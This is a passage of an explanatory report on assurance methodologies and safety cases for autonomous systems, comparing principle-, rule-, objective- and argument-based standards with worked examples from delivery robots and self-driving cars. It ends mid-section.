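# Assurance methodologies for autonomous systems: what form they should take and how detailed they need to be

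## Autonomous systems, assurance and safety cases

An autonomous system can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, crewless ships and some hospital robots. Because these machines can injure people, the organisations that build, buy or license them need good grounds for believing that a particular machine is safe enough to use, and must be able to set out those grounds for others to check. Engineers call this work assurance. An assurance methodology is an ordered set of activities, outputs and argument structures for doing the work and judging the result. Several exist, and they differ in form and in level of detail.

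### Autonomy and automation

The definition above follows *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York manual. It covers some fairly old systems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) counts London's Docklands Light Railway as autonomous because it operates independently of human control. But the railway's surroundings are tightly managed, with physical controls that keep people off the tracks and a signalling system that governs the other trains.

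In *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) instead distinguishes autonomous systems from highly automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. By that test the railway is probably only highly automated. The choice of definition matters little, because McDermid and colleagues single out the same troublesome class of machines, those that work in complex, changing or only partly observable surroundings, towards goals that nobody has fully specified.

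A hypothetical office cart that follows a magnetic strip from the post room to a shelf, and stops when its bumper touches something, is automatic. An autonomous robot would instead take a recipient's name, plan its own route between the desks, recognise people, and choose whether to wait, steer around them or turn back. McDermid and colleagues describe such a machine as running through a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The robot's laser scanner returns a set of distances, its software interprets them as a person walking left, it decides to wait, and it brakes. Any step can go wrong. Even with perfect brakes, the robot will pass too close to a crouching person if its software has labelled that person a box.

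### What assurance adds to testing

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) defines assurance as providing justified confidence in a property of interest, which in engineering is most often safety. A smooth demonstration can easily create confidence without justifying it. Dstl points out that assurance is not a guarantee.

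Assurance draws on several related activities but is distinct from them. A test checks one function against a pass mark. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. If the office robot's specification requires it to stop for anything taller than 30 centimetres, it could pass verification by doing so every time, but fail validation because it runs over the legs of someone lying down to repair a socket. Certification is a decision by a body with the authority to approve a system, often informed by an assurance case. Trust is an attitude, and staff may trust a dangerous robot or avoid a safe one, so assurance is concerned with whether the robot deserves their trust.

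### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim about the system, evidence about its design, construction and tested behaviour, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Standards and guidelines generally specify only the evidence. An argument presumably guided the committees that wrote them, but readers have to reconstruct it.

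Here is part of a safety case for the office robot, with made-up figures. The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe when it delivers parcels on the third floor during working hours. The argument covers the ways the robot could hurt somebody: it might hit a person, block an escape route or drop its load. For collisions, the narrower claim is that the robot stops before it touches anyone in its path. Its top speed is 1 metre per second. In braking trials it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, so it travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.25 metres (1² ÷ (2 × 2)) while braking, or 0.55 metres in all. In separate trials the scanner detects people 3 metres away, so the robot appears to have ample room to stop.

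Then a reviewer asks about someone who steps out of a doorway 0.4 metres ahead. The trials were sound and the robot passed them all, but they do not support the claim in that case. This is a hazardous scenario, a situation in which a decision by the system (here, to pass a door at full speed) could lead to harm. The reviewer's question is also a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The team could answer it by limiting the robot to 0.3 metres per second near doors, which would cut the stopping distance to about 0.11 metres. But the argument would then depend on the robot's ability to locate doors, and the team would need evidence for that too, which a reader with only the test log would have had no particular reason to ask for.

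No number of trials can cover every person in every doorway. Rushby describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the conclusion but does not prove it. Assurance uncertainty is the remaining lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the argument is complete and valid. It is different from the risk that the robot hurts someone. The team compares that risk with an acceptance criterion, the stated threshold for how much remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the office's owner might tolerate one harmless bump in 10,000 deliveries but no fractures.

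Dstl separates evidence about how a team developed the system, such as proof that it followed a sound process, from evidence about the finished product, such as test results. A case generally contains both. Dstl also advises teams to look for evidence against their own system, and warns that a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough.

### Drawing the argument, and reusing it

Large arguments are hard to follow in prose, so many safety engineers draw them in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by volunteers in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN has six main elements.

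| Element | Shape | What it holds | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The robot stops before it touches anyone in its path |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue over each way the robot could hurt someone |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Log of the braking trials |
| Context | Rounded box | The setting in which a claim holds | Third floor, working hours |
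| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left unsupported | The team has found every way the robot could hurt someone |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why it makes sense to argue hazard by hazard |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can end up supporting itself. A tidy diagram can still present a bad argument, and SCSC states that using the notation does not establish the truth of what it depicts. But the diagram lets people see which step they disagree with. In the robot's case, the assumption surely looks weakest.

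Much of this structure could be reused for a different robot. An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in for a particular system. For instance, the main pattern offered by Hawkins and colleagues has a goal that all hazardous scenarios associated with the operation of a system are sufficiently mitigated, with blanks for the system's name (such as "office delivery robot") and the list of scenarios. Most of the work in filling in this pattern is producing the list and defending it as complete.

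The same pattern splits the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe when it goes outside it. The operating domain is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate autonomously. Car makers call it the operational design domain, and the York manual uses "operational domain model" because its method covers more than cars. For the office robot, it might be the third floor with the lights on, the floor dry and no fire alarm sounding. The second claim would cover what the robot does if the alarm goes off while it is halfway down a corridor.

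Defining the operating domain narrowly makes the safety argument easier but the robot less useful. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) gives the example of a parcel robot restricted to fair-weather days and to selected downtown streets with uniform sidewalks, and notes that the robot would be safest if it never left the garage. Streets and offices also change after the domain is defined.

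### Principles, objectives, methodologies and cases

Discussions of safe autonomy often confuse four kinds of document that serve different purposes. One is a principle, a broad statement of what a system or its developers should achieve, such as "The robot should not cause unjustified harm." A principle does not specify how to achieve this or how to test for it, so two competent engineers could examine the same robot and disagree about whether it complies.

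An objective states a specific result to be demonstrated and leaves the means to the developer, for example "Show that the robot stops before it touches a person anywhere in its operating domain." Aviation has long used such objectives. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software, and Rushby observes that they mostly specify what the evidence must accomplish and leave its form open.

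A methodology sets out how to get from a concept to an assurance case. SACE, the York method for whole systems, has eight stages and 31 activities, and the team completes an argument pattern at the end of each stage. A companion method, AMLAS, covers machine-learned components. A methodology may contain objectives and patterns, and it may start from principles. For example, Porter and colleagues turn four ethical principles into goals in an argument pattern.

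The finished case applies to only one system in one setting, so copying it for another is risky, though tempting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could be physically the same in a factory and a retirement home, but the hazards and the ways of controlling them would be quite different.

### Where safety cases came from

The safety case is largely a British invention, and accidents did much to spread it. According to Rushby, the nuclear industry used safety cases for reactor design from the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation of 1965 required them. In the late 1970s, engineers who had to account for computer-based shutdown systems added the requirement for an explicit argument linking evidence to goals. The Robens Report of 1972 had urged that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them and that regulations should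 set goals instead of prescribing methods. Offshore oil and gas was still under an older permit system on 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases, and regulations followed in 1992. According to the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), operators had to demonstrate to HSE that they managed safety adequately and would reduce major-accident risks to the lowest reasonably practicable level. After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation in UK waters without an accepted case.

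### Why autonomy strains the older practice

Those cases concerned plant with people in charge, who do a great deal of safety work themselves. Porter and colleagues describe human decision-makers as historically the primary form of hazard mitigation. Someone pushing a trolley through the office steps around spilt coffee and gets out of the way during a fire drill, though nobody wrote either into the trolley's requirements. Without that person, the developers have to anticipate such situations. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025), trespassers are the example of an uncontrolled factor that human-operated systems can often manage better, and the safety case must also specify how a robot handles its own failures when no one steps in.

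A second difficulty is the number of possible hazards. Hazard analysis traditionally tries to identify what could go wrong and deal with each item, but even ordinary systems have more possibilities than analysts have the resources to explore. Open surroundings make this much worse. Suppose that ten features of the office matter to the robot (lighting, floor surface, crowding and so on) and that each has four possible states. That gives 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million, without considering the order in which things happen. McDermid and colleagues conclude that for many autonomous systems it is only realistic to identify hazards scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether the scenarios are sufficient.

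With conventional code, engineers can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines and tests. A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from examples, so, as Dstl puts it, the training data partially expresses the requirements. If a robot learned to recognise people from photographs that happened to include no wheelchair users, it may miss them, and a reviewer won't find a faulty line in the code. When a test fails, it can be hard to know what to change.

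This last problem affects some designs more than others. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that symbolic approaches, such as agent-based decision-making, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning typically scales better. Developers can also put a simple conventional monitor around a learned component, such as a scanner that cuts the motor whenever anything comes within 0.6 metres. Safety would then depend less on the person-recogniser, but a robot that keeps halting in a busy corridor delivers few parcels and may block the way out.

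McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety concepts still apply to autonomous systems but need supplementing. This seems right, since the braking calculation, for example, is the same whether a person or a machine decides to brake. But Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of 30 specialists, still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Developers of traditional systems can rely on recognised good practice, whereas Dstl found in 2021 that no such consensus existed for autonomous systems, so developers had to argue each case individually.

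A methodology is meant to spare them some of that, and its designers must choose its form and level of detail. They can offer principles, a list of objectives, a set of activities with argument patterns, or some mixture. For the office robot, the instruction "define the operating domain" might be enough, or the methodology might need to require the light level in lux, the width of every door, and a reason for believing that the list includes everything relevant.

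## Where principles stop short of practice

Before an assessor can use a principle such as "avoid unjustified harm" to judge a particular robot, someone has to choose the situations in which the principle matters, write a measurable requirement, devise a test and set a pass mark. They also need to justify each choice in a way that an outsider could check. These choices and justifications make up the gap between principles and practice, which existed well before autonomous systems.

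### The 4+1 principles

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013) condensed the safety standards for software in aircraft, trains, cars and other products into four principles, plus a fifth that applies across the other four. They call this the 4+1 model and regard it as the unchanging core of any software safety argument. Autonomy makes that argument harder to complete. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that gaps in assurance keep AI-based systems from reaching the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems, and they look for the causes in the uncertainty of the assurance arguments. That uncertainty can arise under each of the five principles.

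Under Principle 1, developers must write safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards in the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues want these requirements to name specific failures. For example, the software in some infusion pumps registered one keystroke as several, which could turn a rate of 10 millilitres per hour into 100, and a developer can write a requirement that rules this out. Such a requirement is harder to write for a pedestrian detector that learned from examples, because the number of camera frames in which it can safely miss a person depends on the car's speed, the distance and what the rest of the software does in the meantime.

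Principle 2 is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into more detailed ones. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had sensibly required that the spoilers and thrust reversers work only on the ground. In simplified form, the software allowed the spoilers to deploy only if there were more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition was met. The crew had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it came down on one side, and the wheels on that side slid over the water without spinning fast enough. Neither condition was met, so the software held back the spoilers and reversers, as its specification required, and the pilots could not override it. Two of the 70 people on board died. With a learned component,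 engineers do some of this breaking down by choosing training examples, so there may be no detailed requirement to compare with the intent.

Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because a software error shut down its descent engines too early, and the tests had not adequately checked how the software handled brief signals from the touchdown sensors. Hawkins and colleagues noted that complete testing is especially difficult for software that implements autonomous capabilities. Testers must also decide what counts as success. For example, to score a detector on "recognises pedestrians", they must decide whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian.

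Under Principle 4, developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including behaviour that no requirement mentions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false indications, and its autopilot issued dangerous commands. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when the backup failed too, the software switched back to the broken unit. An engineer could have found that flaw by working through the design, but reading the design of a trained network is much less likely to reveal such a flaw.

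The final principle, 4+1, is that confidence in meeting the other four should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Engineers judged that the two systems would fail independently, so they could accept less confidence in the computerised one. Two pedestrian detectors trained on the same photographs may well miss the same people, so a car maker would need evidence that they fail independently before accepting less confidence in either.

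The standards that Hawkins and colleagues compared were strongest on satisfying requirements, weaker on preserving intent, and weakest on analysing hazards within the software. Machine learning probably causes the most trouble in the last two areas.

### The semantic gap

Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. Machine learning adds another gap, between the specification and what the trained system does.

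Suppose designers want a car to give way to anyone about to use a zebra crossing. They write that it shall yield to any pedestrian within 1 metre of the kerb and facing the road. A jogger approaching from 3 metres back is about to cross, but the wording does not cover her. The team then trains the system on photographs in which most of the people labelled "about to cross" happen to be in mid-stride. The car learns to give way to walkers but drives past a man standing at the kerb with a pram, even though the written requirement covers him.

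A test against the written requirement would expose the second mistake if the test set includes people standing still. It would not expose the first, because the car follows its specification when it fails to yield to the jogger. The system at Warsaw also failed while following its specification, and it involved no machine learning.

More careful writing would help only up to a point. Hawkins and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to put everything into the initial requirement, because later design decisions call for detail that nobody can know at the start. Designers may also not have decided what they want. They might first consider whether the car should wait for two people chatting at the kerb when an engineer asks, and have to decide then.

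### Great Britain's draft principles

Great Britain now faces these problems with self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, and the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is a consultation on a draft with ten principles. Under the draft, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, remain under control, predict and respond to hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should also improve road safety for all, interact safely with other road users and with the emergency services, operate only within their design limits, and suit the territory where they drive.

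The transport secretary will be legally required to have particular regard to these principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and to assess each year how far the whole fleet's performance is consistent with them.

The draft holds automated vehicles to the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government had asked the public in 2025 what this meant, but no clear definition emerged. Respondents listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly, which officials grouped into five themes and turned into principles. They added other principles specific to automated vehicles, such as staying within design limits.

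Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The UK government decided against it, partly because Britain has no large-scale deployments to supply the data. It also pointed out that risk varies between types of road, that local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and that collision figures become available only after a vehicle has been allowed on the road.

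These are good reasons, but they rely heavily on one inference. The government believes that if vehicles show the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers and roads will become safer. An examiner can infer a good deal about a human learner from a short drive, because someone who notices a cyclist in the morning will presumably recognise one in the evening, but a trained system might not. The government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the framework used by driving examiners into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. It is initially for assessing pilot schemes, and the government expects it to support full authorisation later. Whether the inference holds will depend heavily on how many situations those assessments cover.

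The statement is only one part of the planned system. Vehicles will also need technical approval, for which draft United Nations rules would require a safety case, and the government will consult separately on the details of authorisation. The draft statement can therefore fairly leave out pass marks, but somebody still has to set them.

### From one principle to a pass mark

Under the third draft principle, vehicles should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", which includes taking "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". The table uses made-up figures to show one way a developer could turn this into a test. The last column marks the choices that the principle leaves open.

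| Step | What the team writes | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A child runs out from behind a parked van, in daylight, on a dry street with a 20 mph limit | Which hazards to include, and in what weather and light |
| Distance | The child appears 8 metres ahead | How sudden an appearance the car must be able to handle |
| Requirement | The car stops without touching the child | Whether the car must avoid harm or only minimise it |
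| Means | The car passes parked vans at 17 mph or less and brakes within 0.5 seconds | How much delay to accept for a child who is usually not there |
| Test | A dummy 1.1 metres tall crosses a track at 2 metres per second, and a simulator varies the details | What can stand in for a child, and how far to trust the simulator |
| Pass mark | No contact in 60 track runs, and none in at least 9,990 of 10,000 simulated runs | How many failures are tolerable, and how many runs are enough |

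The distance at which the child appears and the requirement the car must meet largely determine how fast it can drive. At 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, a car that takes 0.5 seconds to react travels about 4.5 metres before it brakes. If it then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 5.7 metres to stop, for a total of 10.2 metres. So if the child appears 8 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 12 mph.

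It is unclear whether that car complied with the principle. It braked as hard as it could, so it arguably minimised the harm, but it did not avoid it. To stop within 8 metres, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 17 mph before any child was visible. The word "proactively" seems to favour slowing down in advance, but it does not specify by how much. If the team had chosen 4 metres, the limit would be below 11 mph, and the car would have to drive that slowly along any street lined with vans. One respondent to the UK government warned that overcautious automated vehicles might provoke more aggressive driving from the humans around them.

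In rain the car might slow at only 4 metres per second squared, and would then need 11 metres to stop from 17 mph. The team would have to set a lower speed limit for wet roads or exclude rain from the operating domain.

The pass mark can also hide who bears the risk. If all ten of the collisions the simulator allows involved children in wheelchairs, the average would conceal a disproportionate risk to that group, which developers should avoid under another of the draft principles.

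Engineers can investigate some of these choices, such as whether a dummy looks enough like a child to the car's sensors. No experiment can establish how much delay drivers should accept to protect a child who might be behind a van. That is a judgement about who bears which risks and burdens, and there is a case for leaving it to a regulator rather than the company selling the car. Another developer could make every choice in the table differently and still cite the same principle.

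### What respondents asked for

Many people who commented on the draft liked it but wanted more material to accompany it. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, supports both the careful-and-competent standard and the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets. But it calls further guidance vital to making the statement clear, and it wants assessors to apply the principles flexibly, judging behaviour proportionately and in context.

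The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an association of transport technology organisations, calls the draft a sensible foundation but argues that it needs clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. These may be hard to reconcile with the flexibility techUK wants. If a metric fixed the 8 metres in the example, developers would know what was required of them, but there would be less room to judge a particular street in context.

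Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, objected to the wording. They would require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft only has them "seeking to minimise" it. They also consider "being considerate" around vulnerable road users weaker than the standard the government intends. Stronger verbs would show how seriously the government takes the matter, but a developer would still have to choose the distance, the speed and the pass mark. The National Law Review (2026) remarked that the principles seem to be common sense and difficult to object to, which is partly because they rule out so little until someone has made those choices.

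The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). As of October 2026, the statement is still a draft. According to Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport must analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final version, which the government plans to put before it in 2027. techUK expects the remaining consultation on the wider regulations around the turn of the year.

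### Whether principles could be enough

The argument that principles alone cannot assure a system goes roughly as follows:

1. Assurance requires justified confidence that a particular system has a property in a stated setting.
2. A principle states an aim without a test, so it is compatible with many different requirements and pass marks.
3. Some systems would pass under one of these and fail under another.
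4. For such a system, the verdict therefore depends on choices that the principle does not make.
5. A verdict that depends on choices nobody has justified does not provide justified confidence.
6. So principles alone cannot assure such a system. It also needs specific choices, with reasons for them.

The car that hits the child at 12 mph illustrates the third premise. It meets a requirement to minimise harm by braking hard, but not a requirement to avoid contact.

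The third premise is also the most open to challenge. In a mature field, a short principle might be enough, because competent engineers would apply it in similar ways. This probably happens with some conventional machinery. But Dstl found no such consensus for autonomous systems in 2021, and the British respondents' requests for definitions suggest there still isn't one for cars.

Defenders of principles can reply that they are meant to be general. A principle about hazards can apply to a driverless car as well as a 1990s airliner, unlike a rule about landing-gear weights. Hawkins and colleagues claim that their principles hold across industries and projects, and so help engineers remember a standard's purpose instead of just ticking its boxes. They think it neither feasible nor prudent to prescribe particular verification techniques, because the right ones depend on how critical the software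 is, how far development has got and what technology it uses. McDermid and colleagues give the search for single points of failure as an example of an idea that still applies to autonomous systems.

Detail can also exclude good designs. Suppose the British statement required every car to brake within 0.5 seconds. A car that took 0.7 seconds would be illegal, even if it passed parked vans at 15 mph and so stopped within the same 8 metres. techUK opposes extra prescriptions on operating domains, arguing that manufacturers will define the domain and provide evidence that their vehicles are safe in it. It also supported putting technical specifications in secondary legislation rather than in the 2024 Act, since governments can update secondary legislation more easily as the technology changes.

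This is a good defence of keeping principles short, but it doesn't refute the argument above, which is about principles with no supporting detail. Even techUK's proposals rely on someone supplying that detail, in secondary legislation or in a manufacturer's evidence. While the 2024 Act was still a bill, the UK government promised that the principles would explain the careful-and-competent standard more fully, guide industry on how to build it in, and then shape the technical assessments. The draft describes the standard in terms of behaviours, but the assessments still need scenarios, measurements and pass marks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should write these and how much freedom to leave the developer.

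## Rules, objectives and arguments as forms of methodology

Standards for safety-critical systems take three broad forms, depending on how much they leave the developer to decide about scenarios, measurements and pass marks. A rule-based standard names the activities the developer must carry out. An objective-based standard names the results the developer must show. An argument-based standard requires the developer to make its own case that the system is safe and defend it to a reviewer.

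The table uses made-up requirements to show how each form might deal with the danger that the office delivery robot runs into someone.

| Form | What the standard might require | What the developer decides | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Run 200 braking trials at top speed, with a dummy, on every type of floor in the building | Very little | Whether the team ran the trials, and what happened |
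| Objectives | Show that the robot stops before it touches a person anywhere in its operating domain | How to show it | Whether the evidence is good enough for this objective |
| Arguments | Make the case that the robot is acceptably safe in this office | Which claims to make and how to support them | Whether the whole case holds together |

Most real standards mix these forms, so the labels only describe where a standard puts most of its weight.

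### Rules

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the aircraft software guidelines DO-178C in 2011. DO-178C consists of objectives, so it isn't a pure example of rules. But the objectives mainly concern how a team develops software and what it produces along the way, and teams meet them through a familiar series of activities: writing requirements, refining them until a programmer can work from them, tracing the code back to the requirements, and running tests.

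They also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the office robot's software applies the brakes if the robot is moving and either the scanner detects a person or the bumper touches something. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to meet the requirement.

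| Test | Moving | Person detected | Bumper touched | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | On |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the scanner detects a person, so they isolate that condition. Tests 2 and 3 isolate the bumper, and tests 1 and 4 isolate movement.

An assessor can check this kind of work against a list, and two assessors who look at the same records will usually agree. The developer can budget for it before starting. A company that has never built aircraft software also benefits from lessons others learned from accidents.

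A rule can remain checkable but stop measuring anything useful when the technology changes. The code that runs a trained neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers and contains few decisions, so a single photograph can exercise nearly every line. The robot's team could report almost complete coverage after one test without knowing whether the network recognises people, because that depends on the numbers the network learned and hardly at all on the code around them. Such rules are also slow to replace. DO-178C, published in 2011, replaced a version from 1992.

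ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, was published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others at risk could avoid that harm. The rating determines which methods the standard recommends. For example, it highly recommends the coverage measure above only for software in the most demanding class. This scheme is hard to apply to a car with no driver, because usually nobody on board could avoid the harm. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, so even this fairly prescriptive standard relies partly on argument.

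### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add for cars

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that breaks or a program that crashes. But an automated car can hurt someone even when every part works as intended. For example, its pedestrian detector might be poor at recognising people under umbrellas.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in what designers intended the system to do, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown.

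The umbrella problem starts in the unknown hazardous group. A test driver notices it in the rain, which makes it known, and the team then looks for the conditions that trigger it. Perhaps the detector relies heavily on seeing heads. The team retrains the detector or makes the car drive more slowly in rain, then tests it again, and repeats this until the scenario is no longer hazardous. Targeted testing like this suits known hazards. To find unknown ones, the team has to explore more widely, for instance by driving in varied conditions, and decide when it has explored enough. ISO 21448 requires the team to set a criterion for that decision but doesn't specify the figure.

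ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers AI components in road vehicles and helps developers apply the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that learn from data. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, manage its datasets through a life cycle of their own, and consider how the component will behave in use. For the umbrella problem, this would mean setting a requirement on how often the detector may miss a partly hidden pedestrian, and having a dataset with enough umbrellas to train and test for that.

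The specification also has developers construct an assurance argument for the AI component. The car standards have come to rely more on argument as the technology has become less settled. When nobody can yet list the right methods for a learned pedestrian detector, it is probably sensible to ask the developer why the chosen methods were adequate.

### Objectives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, which also publishes the GSN standard, has a working group that writes objectives for autonomous systems. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) presents the group's first set and divides the subject into three levels. The system level covers what the whole machine does to its surroundings, the computation level covers the software and hardware that produce this behaviour, and the architecture level covers how the parts fit together. In an autonomous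 car, for example, route planning is a computation, while the sensors, brakes and map data are parts of the architecture.

The first release covered only the computation level, partly because the group thought readers would find it the easiest to engage with. It looked at a computation from six angles:

- Adaptation: how developers control changes to the algorithm once it is in use.
- Experience: the data from which it learned.
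- Task: what the system needs from it, and how well it must perform.
- Algorithm: why the team chose this type of algorithm and these settings.
- Software: whether the program faithfully implements the algorithm.
- Hardware: the processors on which it runs, and what else shares them.

Alexander and colleagues thought existing standards already dealt adequately with much of the software and hardware, so most of the new difficulty lies in the other four. Each objective came with examples of how a team might satisfy it, to show that this was feasible, but teams could use other means. The group judged its objectives necessary for a safety argument but not sufficient. It acknowledged that they came from theory and that nobody had yet tried them in practice.

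Objectives of this kind can apply to very different systems. The 2019 document illustrates its levels with a car and a medical diagnosis system, which would share almost no test procedures. But both need training data that resembles what they will encounter in use, so one objective can cover both. The same objective can also still apply after a particular type of neural network has been replaced.

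The drawback is vague wording. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (2022), the working group's later edition, acknowledges that it sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that it can apply widely. Users have to describe and justify how they interpret these words.

Objectives with vague wording end up depending on arguments. Suppose an objective requires the office robot's training data to be suitably representative. One team spends a month photographing the office, including its night cleaners and a colleague who uses a wheelchair. Another downloads 100,000 stock photographs of offices. Each team can call its data suitable, and the objective doesn't determine which team is right. But to meet the objective, the second team has to explain why stock photographs are good enough, and that explanation is a small assurance argument.

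Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, first issued UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020. It requires a safety case and provides a long list of topics for the case to cover. Some topics are compulsory, while a developer can leave out others, in many cases only by giving a reason. UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests.

A long list of topics is useful because people forget things. The robot team ran good braking trials but had not thought about somebody stepping out of a doorway, and a prompt about people suddenly appearing at close range might have reminded them. But a team can appear thorough by writing a weak paragraph under every heading. The list also covers only what its writers had thought of when they published it, although it is easier to revise than a set of test procedures.

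### Arguments

The purest argument-based standards require a case but specify little about its contents. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56, for instance, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

An argument can fit designs that no standards committee has foreseen. Suppose a company builds a soft foam delivery robot that weighs 5 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second. Its energy in a collision is about 0.2 joules (½ × 5 × 0.3²), compared with 20 joules for a 40-kilogram robot at 1 metre per second. The company could argue that the robot is safe because it does no harm when it bumps into people. A rule that demanded 200 braking trials would waste the company's time, and an objective that the robot never touch anyone would rule out what may well be the safer machine. The company's argument would still have to cover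 the risk of people tripping over the robot, which is perhaps the real danger.

But a reviewer has to compare the two robots. The case for the heavy one relies on simulations of how often it hits people, while the case for the foam one relies on how little it hurts them. The cases use different measures and may not cover the same hazards. The reviewer also knows less about each robot than its developer does. A persuasive writer could make the less safe robot look better, and another reviewer might reach a different verdict. Argument patterns and lists of topics, like the one in UL 4600, reduce this problem by giving cases a common structure, which takes some freedom away from the developer.

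The German research project ExamAI, led by the German Informatics Society in the early 2020s, nonetheless proposed audits based on assurance cases. It studied how to test and audit AI in factories and personnel management. An auditor normally compares a product with a standard, but this doesn't work well when no settled standard specifies how to test, for example, the machine-learning system a factory robot uses to detect people. If the developer has to present an assurance case, the auditor can examine whether the claims address the actual risks, whether the measures fit the claims, and whether the evidence supports them.

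This is a reasonable answer to the absence of standards, but it makes the audit harder. The auditor must judge whether 200 trials were the right evidence, not just check that someone ran them, and that takes expertise in both robots and machine learning, which few people have. The best defence of the proposal is probably that it suits an early stage. After auditors have read 50 cases for similar factory robots, they will know which arguments often fail and which tests everyone runs, and a committee could turn some of that into rules.

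### Different forms for different layers

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) divide an autonomous system's decision-making into three layers, whereas the discussion so far has treated a machine as one thing to certify. They call the layers reactions, rules and principles. Here "rules" and "principles" describe how the machine behaves, not the forms of standard discussed above.

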